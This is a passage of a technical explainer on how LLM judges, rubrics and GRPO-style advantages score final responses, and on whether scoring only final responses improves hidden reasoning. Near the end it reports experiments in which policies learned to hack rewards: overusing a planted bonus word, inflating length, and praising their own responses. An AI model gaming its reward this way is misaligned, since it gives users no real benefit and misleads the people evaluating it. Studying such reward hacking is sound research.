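If the $84 menu beats two of three other menus and ties with the third, its reward is 2.5/3 = 0.83, with the tie counted as half a win. Comparing every pair of 16 menus in both orders takes 240 judge calls. Comparing each menu with one fixed reference menu takes only 32, but then each reward can only be 0, ½ or 1. A win rate within a group measures only how a menu compares with the others in that group. If all four menus contain peanuts, the least bad one can still get a reward of 1.

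A *rubric* replaces the overall verdict with several narrower ones. In the version that Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, used for training, each criterion has a number of points, which can be negative for a fault. A judge reads the prompt, the response and one criterion, and decides whether the response meets it. The reward is

> reward = (b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + … + bₙpₙ) / (sum of the positive points)

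where p is the number of points for a criterion and b is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Here is a rubric for the dinner plan with three criteria, applied to the two menus:

| Criterion | Points | $84 menu | $75 menu with peanut noodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists seven dinners that cost $90 or less in total | +6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gives a cooking time for every dinner | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Includes a dish that contains nuts | −8 | 0 | −8 |
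| Sum | | 6 | −2 |

Each menu's reward is its score divided by 8, the sum of the positive points, so the $84 menu gets 6/8 = 0.75 and the other gets −2/8 = −0.25. Most rewards fall between 0 and 1, but a serious fault can make one negative. The points also determine how much each quality matters. Adding cooking times would raise the first menu's reward by 0.25, while taking the peanuts out of the second would raise its reward by 1.

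A rubric makes the score easier to inspect, because developers can see which criteria a response lost points on. Zhou and colleagues consider a rubric more robust than a single overall score. But the judge can still get a criterion wrong, and it gives no credit for anything the rubric leaves out. The $84 menu's note about checking labels earns no points under this rubric, though a parent might care more about it than about the cooking times.

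### Agreement on answers is not agreement on reasoning

In all of these methods, the judge can work from the final response alone. The people who voted on MT-Bench also read only questions and answers. If every model had written a hidden reasoning trace, shuffling the traces among the answers would change neither the human votes nor GPT-4's verdicts. Agreement of 85%, or even 100%, therefore doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

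The careful and careless traces for the dinner plan produce the same menu, so both outputs score 0.75 on the rubric. People who saw only the menus would also have no reason to vote differently on them. Their agreement with the judge would confirm that 0.75 was a fair score for the menu, but not that the policy had thought about the child.

A good answer is often some evidence of good reasoning, since a policy that ignores allergies when planning menus will eventually suggest a dish that a guest is allergic to. The strength of that evidence depends on the policy and the task, and the judge's agreement rate with people doesn't measure it. The judge's explanation doesn't measure it either, because it gives reasons for the verdict, not the policy's reasons for choosing the menu. A developer could give the judge the reasoning trace and a checklist, but people would have to read and compare the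 traces themselves to validate those scores, because their votes on menus don't assess the reasoning.

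## What does a policy learn when different reasoning paths earn similar scores?

Most current training methods score several outputs for the same prompt and update the policy based on how the scores compare. A dinner plan that scores 8 becomes more likely if the other plans scored 6, and less likely if they scored 9. The effect of two similar scores therefore depends on how the algorithm turns scores into updates.

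### The advantage formula

The most widely copied method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek-AI later used for R1-Zero. The policy writes a group of outputs for one prompt, often 8 or 16, and the scorer gives each a reward. GRPO then calculates each output's *advantage*:

> advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

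The standard deviation measures how far the rewards typically lie from their mean. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Every token in an output, including the reasoning trace, receives the same advantage. If the careful output for the dinner plan has an advantage of +1, training equally reinforces the step that ruled out satay, the sum that came to $84 and every "the" in the menu. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) counts this among the main weaknesses of current methods.

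*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps GRPO's advantage formula but changes other parts of the method, including the limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability. The usual limit is 20%, so the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 1.2% for a token that starts at 1%, while a token at 90% can rise almost to certainty. DAPO increases the limit to 28%. Even so, a rare step in a trace, such as checking for allergies, can become common only over many updates.

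### Four groups of eight

Suppose the policy writes eight dinner plans. Four score 0.9 and four score 0.5, so the mean is 0.7, every score is 0.2 away from it, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If the scores were 0.705 and 0.704 instead, the mean would be 0.7045 and every score would be only 0.0005 away from it, but the advantages would still be +1 and −1.

| Scores of the eight plans | Standard deviation | Advantages |
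|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.9, four at 0.5 | 0.2 | +1 and −1 |
| Four at 0.705, four at 0.704 | 0.0005 | +1 and −1 |
| One at 0.705, seven at 0.704 | 0.00033 | +2.65 and −0.38 |
| Eight at 0.7 | 0 | 0 for all |

Developers usually add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero in the last group. This also slightly shrinks the advantages in the second and third groups. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the scores. The higher-scoring output gets +1 and the other gets −1, however close their scores were.

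An LLM judge that grades in whole numbers may give all eight plans an 8, in which case the policy learns nothing from the group. A reward model returns long decimals that almost never tie exactly, so nearly every group leads to a full-sized update, even when the plans are equally good. If 0.705 and 0.704 were raw Bradley-Terry scores, the reward model would be predicting that labellers prefer the first plan 50.025% of the time, but GRPO would treat the gap between them like the gap between 0.9 and 0.5.

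Whole-number grades can cause the second problem too. If a judge gives seven plans an 8 and one a 7, the plan with the 7 gets an advantage of −2.65, even if the judge would have given it an 8 on another try.

### How the division magnifies errors

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each reward as the response's true quality plus a random error. The variance of the rewards (the square of their standard deviation) is then roughly the variance of the quality plus the variance of the errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, they make up 20% of the variance in a group where quality has a standard deviation of 1.0, but 96% in a group of nearly equal plans where quality has a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation gives both groups the same influence on the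 policy.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives how the minimum squared error of the update that GRPO calculates from a prompt's outputs depends on the variance of their rewards. For a given level of noise, the two are inversely proportional, so halving the variance doubles the minimum error.

In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a policy writes lists of recommendations, and the reward for an item can be the share of people who named it. If only one list in a group scores, it gets the same advantage whether one person out of 40 named its item or all 40 did. One model's training broke down after about 850 steps with this reward. Another trained normally once the researchers added a control on length, so they call the problem a worst case.

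### Dropping tied groups

DAPO handles exact ties with *dynamic sampling*, which discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Without this step, tied groups would have zero advantage and contribute nothing to the update, and the fewer groups left would give a noisier estimate of which way to adjust the policy. Ties among correct answers become more common during training as the policy learns to answer more prompts correctly every time.

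The DAPO team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with 16 outputs per prompt. Adding dynamic sampling raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, from 42% to 50%. Dynamic sampling was the last of five additions to plain GRPO and produced the largest gain. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a smaller study, found that it did not improve accuracy and that each training step needed more computation.

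*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling concentrates training on prompts of medium difficulty. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 44% of groups, so the method often discards the problems from which the policy has most to learn. The paper proposes adapting the number of samples to the prompt, so that hard prompts have a better chance of producing at least one success. In the dinner plan example, if the policy always suggests a dish with nuts and the judge gives every plan a 0, dropping the group saves room in the batch but doesn't help the policy learn to plan for a child with an allergy.

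Dropping ties also wouldn't remove the group with scores of 0.705 and 0.704, because those scores differ. With a reward model, the filter would hardly ever remove a group unless developers also set a minimum spread, and they would then have to decide how small a difference is too small to trust.

### Leaving out the division

A simpler remedy for near ties is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* as part of Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". The plans that scored 0.9 and 0.5 then get advantages of +0.2 and −0.2, while those that scored 0.705 and 0.704 get +0.0005 and −0.0005. The first group now has 400 times as much influence per output as the second.

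The team was working with right-or-wrong rewards, and objected that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. But when such rewards are not all equal in a group of eight, their standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so one group's weight can be at most about 1.5 times another's. Continuous scores have no such limit, so the choice of whether to divide matters more for open-ended tasks.

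Li and colleagues tested leaving out the division on open-ended requests. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 prompts from real users, using a reward model to score eight outputs per prompt. Leaving out the division raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. The model's answers also became a little more varied. GPT-4o judged both benchmarks, so some of the gain could reflect its biases. On maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference, as they would expect from their account of noise.

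*AlphaBet* (2026) found a different harm in a policy trained to forecast events. It was rewarded using scoring rules that give honest probabilities the best average score. With the division, the policy's probabilities became too extreme, although the outcome it favoured was right about as often. Because the divisor depends on the scores, it can change which behaviour training rewards most, as well as the speed of training.

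*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out the division by the standard deviation reduces advantages by nearly a factor of three in some groups of eight outputs with right-or-wrong rewards. The reduction is largest when only one output succeeds, and that may be the most useful success in the batch. A higher learning rate can compensate for smaller updates overall, but it can't restore the extra weight that the division gave to rare successes.

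### When an accurate scorer barely separates outputs

Small score differences can also be correct, and in that case ignoring them slows training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this problem through *reward variance*, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's outputs for one prompt. Accuracy depends only on whether the reward model ranks outputs correctly, so a model that gives 0.705 to every good plan and 0.704 to every bad one has perfect accuracy but almost no reward variance.

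Their first theorem gives a minimum for how long training takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount:

> time ≥ constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If a developer divided every score by 1,000, the variance would fall by a factor of a million and the minimum time would rise by a factor of 100. The policy's adjustments depend on differences between the scores of outputs it is likely to write, so they are tiny when those scores are nearly equal. The proof also rules out a sudden acceleration later, because the quantities that control how fast the adjustments can grow are tiny too.

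A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly. The inaccurate model only needs to give one good output a much higher score than all the others. This proof uses a simplified policy that stores a separate number for every possible output, and both theorems assume exact updates instead of estimates from samples.

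The team then trained a small language model, Pythia 2.8B, on general requests. ArmoRM, the older reward model that supplied many of Skywork's labels, stood in for true human preferences. The team trained five reward models on ArmoRM's rankings and made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's own scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This kept every ranking correct but almost eliminated the score differences on those prompts. The sixth model was 100% accurate, compared with 59% to 66% for the other five on the policy's own outputs, but training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly.

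Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass of training, while accuracy on the policy's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28. Six models is a small sample, and one of them was designed to demonstrate the effect. In four repeats with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation for variance was only 0.26 to 0.41, and in one of these accuracy predicted the gain better than variance did. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than variance alone in all five experiments.

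High reward variance alone does not guarantee a large gain in true reward. In a test of four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B separated outputs most widely for every policy and produced the largest gain in its own score. Because it was less accurate, the true reward rose less than that gain suggested, and for Pythia 1B it rose less than with any of the other three. The best reward model also depended on the policy. One version of Llama 3.2 1B improved most with a reward model that scored 74.5 on RewardBench, but another version improved least with it and most with one that scored 90.9.

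These experiments mostly used RLOO with two outputs per prompt. RLOO compares an output's reward with the mean reward of the other outputs but does not divide by the standard deviation, so small differences stay small. Razin and colleagues also used GRPO to repeat the comparison of public reward models, but not the test of the perfectly accurate model. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which would cancel the factor of 0.001 almost exactly, so that model should work about as well under GRPO as the original ArmoRM scores.

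So the division helps when small score differences are accurate and does harm when they are mostly error. The second case is probably more common for open-ended tasks. Even people often disagree about which of two good menus is better, and the reward models in these experiments ranked the policy's own outputs correctly only about two thirds of the time.

### Is guidance from final scores limited?

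Liu and colleagues at Nankai University argue that scores for final responses give "limited guidance" about which reasoning is better when several responses score alike. They therefore add a reward for the reasoning trace, the Thinking Checklist Reward. Their argument is right about a single group of responses, but a policy learns from thousands of groups, and careless reasoning won't always happen to produce a response that scores as well as the others.

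The useful quantity is the *value* of a trace, meaning the expected score of the responses it leads to:

> value of a trace = sum over all responses of (probability of the response after that trace × its score)

Suppose a scorer gives 1 to a menu that suits the family and 0 to any other. Careful reasoning traces lead to a suitable menu 90% of the time and careless ones 60% of the time, so their expected scores are 0.9 and 0.6. If the policy writes one trace of each kind, both menus suit the family 54% of the time and neither does 4% of the time, so the scores tie in 58% of pairs. The careful trace scores higher in 36% of pairs and the careless one in 6%.

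Most pairs of a careful and a careless trace get equal scores, so the policy learns nothing about carefulness from them. When the scores differ, the careful trace scores higher six times out of seven. In a group with four traces of each kind, the average score is 0.75. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, a careless trace gets an advantage of about +0.25 in the 60% of cases where it succeeds and −0.75 in the 40% where it fails. Its average advantage is therefore −0.15, compared with +0.15 for a careful trace. Training often reinforces a careless trace that happened to produce a good menu, but over many groups it makes carelessness less common, even though the scorer never reads a trace.

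How quickly this happens depends on the gap between the two values. The last column of this table shows how many pairs are needed before the average score difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

| Success rate, careful and careless | Tied pairs | Careful trace wins | Careless trace wins | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 58% | 36% | 6% | about 15 |
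| 90% and 80% | 74% | 18% | 8% | 100 |
| 90% and 88% | 80.4% | 10.8% | 8.8% | about 2,000 |
| 90% and 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% | no number is enough |

Two thousand pairs would take about eight steps at R1-Zero's rate of 512 outputs per step, which is a small part of a large training run. But every pair would have to contrast a careful trace with a careless one, and real traces differ in many other ways that also affect the score. If only 1% of traces are careful, 92% of groups of eight contain none, so those groups can't be used to compare the two kinds.

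### Noise and indifference

Similar scores can reflect two problems. The first is *noise*, where one trace scores higher on average but a single score is a poor guide to which one. The second is *indifference*, where both traces have the same average score, so more samples will never separate them.

Noise comes partly from luck, as when a careless trace happens to produce a menu without nuts, and partly from errors in the score. Sampling more outputs per prompt or training for more steps reduces its effect by averaging, and a better scorer can also help. But averaging only reduces errors that vary from one response to another. If a reward model gives a bonus to every cheerful menu, any trace that leads to cheerfulness earns more reward, and more training only makes the policy more cheerful.

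When the scores favour neither trace, other influences determine which one becomes more common. A run of lucky scores can make either trace more frequent. The penalty for drifting from the starting model favours whatever the policy did before training. The formula itself can also favour one trace. GRPO divides each output's contribution by its length, which Liu, Chen and colleagues found favours short outputs among those with positive advantages and long ones among those with negative advantages. Their method leaves out this division as well.

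The Nankai team had GPT-4o score both the final responses and the reasoning traces of several Qwen3 models, and found that trace scores varied widely among responses of similar rank. This doesn't show whether final scores are insensitive to the quality of the reasoning or only a noisy measure of it, because each trace was paired with a single sampled response, whose score may have been far from the average for that trace. The two scores had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.50, which suggests that traces with better scores do tend to lead to better responses. If so, final scores would give the policy some guidance about reasoning, though it may be slow to take effect.

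### When indifference matters

Two reasoning traces can earn the same average reward because the scorer misses a real difference between the responses they produce. Suppose the policy writes menus for a child with a nut allergy, and the judge doesn't account for the nuts usually found in pesto. A trace that rules out pesto then earns no more than one that overlooks it, even though the difference affects the child's safety, and sampling more menus doesn't help. A scorer that recognised pesto as a risk would score the careful trace's menus higher, so the remedy in this case need not involve reading the trace.

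Policies can also earn the same scores because the training prompts don't test how they differ. If no household in the training data has an allergy, a policy that checks for allergies and one that never does will score the same, even with a perfect judge. The one that never checks will fail only after release, when a parent mentions a nut allergy. Adding households with allergies to the training prompts would make the policies' average scores differ, and more samples can make that difference detectable despite noise. For rare or unforeseen situations, developers may not know which prompts to add.

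Sometimes people need the reasoning trace itself. A teacher might want working that a student can follow, or a developer might read traces to find out why a policy chose a dish. Two traces can lead to equally good menus even if only one gives readers the information they need, and a score for the menu alone does not reward the policy for producing the more useful trace.

Rewarding both ways of reasoning equally does no harm if nobody needs the trace and both lead to equally good menus for every household the policy will serve. The developers might then prefer the shorter trace because it takes less compute to generate.

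## Does scoring only the final response still improve the reasoning?

Scores for final responses can improve a policy's reasoning only if better traces tend to lead to higher-scoring responses. Bhaskar and colleagues, at Princeton, tested how well this works on ordinary chat requests. In their method, *reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking* (RLMT), the policy writes a trace and then a response, and a Skywork reward model scores the response without seeing the trace. Training tries to maximise the average reward:

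> average over prompts x of [ average over outputs (z, y) of r(x, y) ]

Here z is the trace, y is the final response and r is the reward model's score, which does not depend on z.

### Matched policies with and without a trace

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using both the base models, which had only learned to predict text, and the instruct models, which already worked as assistants. Most models first learned to imitate about 6,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team couldn't see Gemini's own reasoning, so it asked Gemini to write a plan before each response. In a second set of runs, which the paper calls "zero" training, the base models skipped the imitation step and got only an instruction to think before answering.

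Reinforcement learning then used about 7,500 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In the main runs, the policy wrote eight outputs per prompt, Skywork's 8B model from 2024 scored the responses, and GRPO updated the policy over 120 steps. The paper's formula for GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so under that formula, groups with nearly equal scores would have had little influence on the update.

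For every thinking policy, the team used the same prompts, reward model and algorithm to train a counterpart that answered directly. If a counterpart had a warm-up, it learned to imitate the same Gemini responses with the plans removed.

Three benchmarks tested chat. WildBench has 1,024 user requests, each with its own checklist. A judge uses the checklist to compare the policy's response with one from GPT-4, on a scale from −100 to 100. AlpacaEval 2 gives a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length. Arena-Hard v2 has 500 difficult requests and corrects for style. Each cell in the first three columns below gives the score without a trace, then the score with one. The last two columns give the thinking policy's lead on the average of the three benchmarks.

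| Starting model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Lead before RL | Lead after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 33.2, 38.1 | 46.7, 52.3 | 16.3, 15.9 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen base | 28.9, 31.0 | 51.0, 54.0 | 13.1, 19.1 | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama instruct | 42.0, 50.4 | 45.6, 58.7 | 19.9, 22.9 | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen instruct | 37.4, 46.3 | 41.6, 50.5 | 16.3, 20.8 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama base, no warm-up | −4.8, 7.2 | 29.8, 34.0 | 4.5, 5.6 | −0.3 | 5.8 |
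| Qwen base, no warm-up | 13.4, 22.2 | 48.4, 54.0 | 8.8, 10.8 | −1.0 | 5.5 |

The thinking policies scored 3.3 to 8.2 points higher. The team repeated all six comparisons with two other algorithms, PPO and DPO. The thinking policy had the higher chat average in 17 of the 18 pairs and tied in the other.

For the two base models with a warm-up, imitating Gemini's plans gave the thinking policy a larger lead before reinforcement learning than it had afterward, so those two rows are weak evidence that reinforcement learning made the traces more useful. The thinking policies without a warm-up are stronger evidence, because they never saw Gemini's plans and started slightly behind their counterparts but finished more than five points ahead. Some of that gain may come from simply learning to use the thinking format.

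Asking a model to plan without training it to do so did not produce the same benefit. Prompting the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to think first lowered its WildBench score from 16.3 to −14.5 and its AlpacaEval win rate from 42.0% to 21.8%. The number of training prompts also mattered. The thinking policy built on the Llama base model reached a chat average of 32.1 with about 2,000 prompts and 35.4 with the full set. Its non-thinking counterpart reached 32.1 with the full set. This fits the idea that final scores are a noisy training signal for reasoning, so a policy needs many examples to learn from them.

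The gains were smaller outside chat. Across seven benchmarks, which also covered creative writing, factual knowledge and following instructions, the thinking policies trained with GRPO scored 1.5 to 3.9 points higher than the non-thinking ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, the two did about equally well. Similarly, *RRC* (2026) reports that removing the traces from policies built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct did not noticeably lower their scores on some knowledge and maths benchmarks, and occasionally raised them slightly.

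### How much depends on the reward model

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the Llama base runs with two other reward models, the newer Skywork-V2 and the older and weaker ArmoRM.

| Reward model | Chat average, without and with a trace | Seven-benchmark average, without and with a trace |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 7.1, 11.5 | 28.3, 31.2 |
| ArmoRM | 8.8, 14.8 | 29.6, 30.2 |
| Skywork, 2024 | 32.1, 35.4 | 40.5, 42.1 |
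| Skywork-V2 | 33.1, 39.0 | 41.0, 42.6 |

Thinking improved chat performance with all three reward models, but the choice of reward model mattered far more than whether the policy wrote a reasoning trace. Reinforcement learning with ArmoRM lowered the thinking policy's average across seven benchmarks. The policy's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 29.7% to 43.3%, but its creative-writing score fell from 75.1 to 63.3 and its WildBench score from −1.6 to −5.9.

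Skywork-V2, the best reward model, maintained most scores outside chat, which supports the paper's conclusion that a strong reward model can maintain performance there. But the thinking policy's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.1 to 47.7.

The policies also got worse at following simple instructions such as "do not use commas", which IFEval tests. The original Llama instruct model scored 75.6. After training with Skywork's 2024 model, the non-thinking policy scored 61.2 and the thinking policy 57.1. The team attributes the drop to the reward model, which probably has difficulty telling whether a response followed such an instruction because it was trained on preferences. If so, the score doesn't depend on whether the rule appears in the trace.

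### A reward model compared with a verifier

The maths-trained thinking models that the Princeton team tested averaged between 8.2 and 37.4 across the three chat benchmarks and creative writing, compared with 48.3 for the team's own Qwen instruct policy. But those models differed from the Qwen policy in both their training prompts and their rewards, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two caused the gap.

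In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They trained Qwen3 4B Base on 5,000 prompts in each run, using PPO with almost identical settings. The maths prompts were competition problems, the web prompts were questions from many fields with known answers, and the chat prompts were open-ended requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which checked only the final answer against a reference, or from Skywork-V2, a reward model that scored the whole output without a reference.

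| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On the maths prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 4.4 points and the Arena-Hard win rate by 1.6. The Arena-Hard gain could be chance, because most scores differed by up to about two points between two runs of another configuration. On the web questions, the same change added 12.7 and 7.8 points. The gains were probably larger there because a verifier gives all correct answers the same reward, and correct answers to questions about business or history can differ much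 more in clarity and detail than correct answers to competition problems.

Chat training with a reward model kept its advantage in several checks. Training with Skywork-V2 models of 3 and 4 billion parameters led to somewhat lower AlpacaEval scores (about 54%) but slightly higher Arena-Hard scores. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave every policy much lower scores but still scored the policy trained on chat well above the two trained with verifiers. The chat policy wrote longer responses, but after Arena-Hard's correction for length and formatting it still scored 77.0%, compared with 62.8% for the policy trained with the maths verifier.

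Yin and colleagues found that training on chat prompts with a reward model improved maths almost as much as training on maths with a verifier, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned maths. The share of MATH-500 problems with a reasoning error fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after chat training, compared with 19.6% after maths training. So a score based on preferences can improve reasoning without an answer key. But they trained without a separate thinking trace, and the reward model scored responses that included any written working. The result therefore supports using a reward model on open-ended tasks, but it doesn't show whether scoring only the final response improves hidden reasoning.

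### Human ratings and reward hacking

Language models judged all the chat benchmarks in the Princeton study, and they may share some of Skywork's biases. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore ranked responses to 50 WildBench prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one. The thinking policy built on the 8B Llama base model beat its non-thinking counterpart on 62% of prompts and the 70B Llama on 60%. These results agree with the judges' results, but the sample is small. If the thinking and non-thinking policies were equally good, a split of 31 to 19 or wider would occur about 12% of the time.

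The team also tested whether thinking makes a policy more prone to reward hacking. First it planted a flaw in the reward by adding 6.81 points to any response containing the word "absolutely". On Skywork's scale, a lead of 6.81 points means a predicted preference of more than 99% for the higher-scoring response. After 40 training steps, 15% of the thinking policy's outputs contained the word, compared with 3% of the non-thinking policy's. After 70 steps the figures were 96% and 19%, and after 100 steps both policies used it in almost every output. The thinking policy learned to exploit the flaw sooner, but each policy was trained only once, so some of the difference in timing could be luck.

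Then the team looked for habits that the ordinary Skywork reward had encouraged, by comparing responses from before and after reinforcement learning.

| Change during training | Without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Words per response | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points per response | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Responses that end by inviting another request | +18 points | +23 points |
| Responses that praise themselves | +11 points | +22 points |

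According to the paper, the non-thinking policy hacks the reward with bullet lists, while the thinking policy does so with subtler habits. But all four habits became more common in both policies, so the difference is one of degree. Some of these changes aren't hacking, since bullet points can make a dinner plan easier to read. Calling the plan "comprehensive" doesn't make it more useful, though, and the thinking policy picked up that habit about twice as strongly as the non-thinking one. Correcting for length or formatting would not remove an advantage gained through such self-praise, so it may account for some of the thinking policies' lead with LLM judges.

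### Scoring the trace as well

Bhaskar and colleagues found that the Llama base policy did worse on average when the reward model scored the trace and response together instead of the response alone. The seven-benchmark average fell from 42.1 to 36.4, and the Arena-Hard score fell from 15.9 to 9.2. Two benchmarks improved slightly: IFBench, a test of precise instructions, rose from 15.6 to 18.0, and MMLU-Redux rose from 61.7 to 62.1.

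The resulting policy still scored above its average of 31.2 before reinforcement learning, but below the 40.5 averaged by the policy that never wrote a trace. Including the trace in the score therefore lowered the average by more than thinking had raised it.

The team attributes this to the reward model being poorly calibrated for internal reasoning. This is plausible, because Skywork was trained on replies written for users, not on traces with false starts and corrections. A trace that reads like a polished reply might score higher but be less useful for planning the response.

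However, the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The reward model gave the trace and the final response a single combined score, so a polished trace could make up for a weaker final response. This could happen even with a scorer that judged traces well, and the benchmarks measured only the final responses. Researchers could instead score the trace separately, with a judge designed for it. Liu and colleagues at Nankai University used such a judge as a baseline, instructing it to grade only the trace and not to reward length by itself. The Princeton ablation is good evidence against feeding traces to a reward model trained on chat replies, but much weaker evidence against rewarding reasoning at all.

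### How the traces changed

To see how training had changed the traces, the Princeton team compared its best policy, built on Llama instruct, with the same model before reinforcement learning. The team used GPT-4.1-mini to list the characteristics of both models' traces for WildBench prompts and identify recurring differences. GPT-4.1-mini then judged which model showed each characteristic more strongly across all 1,024 prompts.

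Before reinforcement learning, the model usually outlined sections and subsections in order and worked from a checklist. Afterwards, it tended to list the constraints first, group related ideas, and then plan the details. It also went back to revise earlier parts of the plan. For the dinner request, this would mean starting with the allergy and the $90, and perhaps changing Monday's meal after pricing Thursday's. In one of the runs without a warm-up, traces and responses both grew longer during training.

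Bhaskar and colleagues see these as habits of good writers. They may be right, but GPT-4.1-mini judged how the traces differed, not which were better, and a habit can become more common without improving the response. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues warn in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* that training can make traces look more deliberative without strengthening the behaviours most closely tied to correct answers. They measure how much accuracy changes when a behaviour is present in a trace. The Princeton study has no equivalent measure of whether behaviours such as revising a plan are linked to better responses.

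There is some evidence that the responses depend on the traces. The thinking policy built on the Llama base model produced traces averaging about 260 tokens. When the team forced this policy to stop thinking after 127 tokens, its chat average fell from 35.4 to 27.2, below the 32.1 of the policy trained to answer directly. When the team made it think past 512 tokens, the average rose to 37.5. Some of the drop may come from the interruption itself, since the policy had not learned to answer from an incomplete trace. The experiment also can't show which parts of a trace matter.

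Other studies give reason to check this more closely. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures a trace's influence on the answer separately from accuracy. In a model trained only on outcome rewards, more influential traces were more likely to contain concrete steps and explicit calculations. In *SAIL-RL* (2025), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, and tested it on science and maths questions. When they rewarded only the answer, the model's traces and answers became progressively less consistent with each other late in training. Adding a reward for the thinking kept them consistent. Those questions have checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to open-ended tasks. But the Princeton runs lasted only 120 steps, which may be too short for such a problem to appear.

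A more direct test would be to edit a trace and see how the response changes. For example, researchers could delete the sentence that rules out satay and pesto, have the policy write the menu from the rest of the trace, and count how often nuts appear. They could also have people grade traces from before and after training. The Princeton team did neither, so its policies may have learned to plan better, or to write plans that lead to responses Skywork scores highly.

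## Would finer or more accurate scores of the final response solve the problem?

Better scores would solve part of the problem. Some ties occur because the scoring scale is too coarse to separate two dinner plans of different quality, and some score differences are misleading because the scorer makes mistakes. Developers can work on both without showing the scorer the reasoning trace. But a judge that does better on a test doesn't always train a better policy, and some differences between traces don't appear in the final response, so scoring it can't detect them.

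### How often scores tie

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured ties during GRPO training on medical and scientific questions. The policies, two small Qwen models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote eight responses to each question. A judge checked every response against a rubric made for that question, one criterion at a time. In the standard set-up, it wrote a short critique and then gave a verdict of true or false. The judge was either a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters or OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-20b.

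The team used two measures. The *response-level tie rate* is the share of pairs within a group that have exactly the same reward, averaged over all groups. The *group-level uniformity rate* is the share of groups in which every response has the same reward.

In the paper's example, six of the eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and 15 of those pairs are tied, so the tie rate is 53.6%. The group still contributes to training because its scores are not all equal. GRPO's formula would give each of the six tied responses an advantage of +0.47, the response scoring 0.6 an advantage of −0.28, and the response scoring 0 an advantage of −2.56. The policy would mainly learn to avoid whatever earned the zero, and would learn nothing about which of the six tied responses was best.

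This table gives the measured rates in the first 80 steps of training. Each cell has the share of tied pairs, then the share of uniform groups.

| Policy | Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 36.3%, 7.3% | 32.5%, 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | gpt-oss-20b | 30.8%, 4.4% | 32.8%, 6.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0%, 8.4% | 26.3%, 2.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | gpt-oss-20b | 34.8%, 6.2% | 28.9%, 4.3% |

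On average, about a third of pairs tied, but only about one group in 18 was uniform. A filter that drops uniform groups, like DAPO's, would therefore keep most of the ties.

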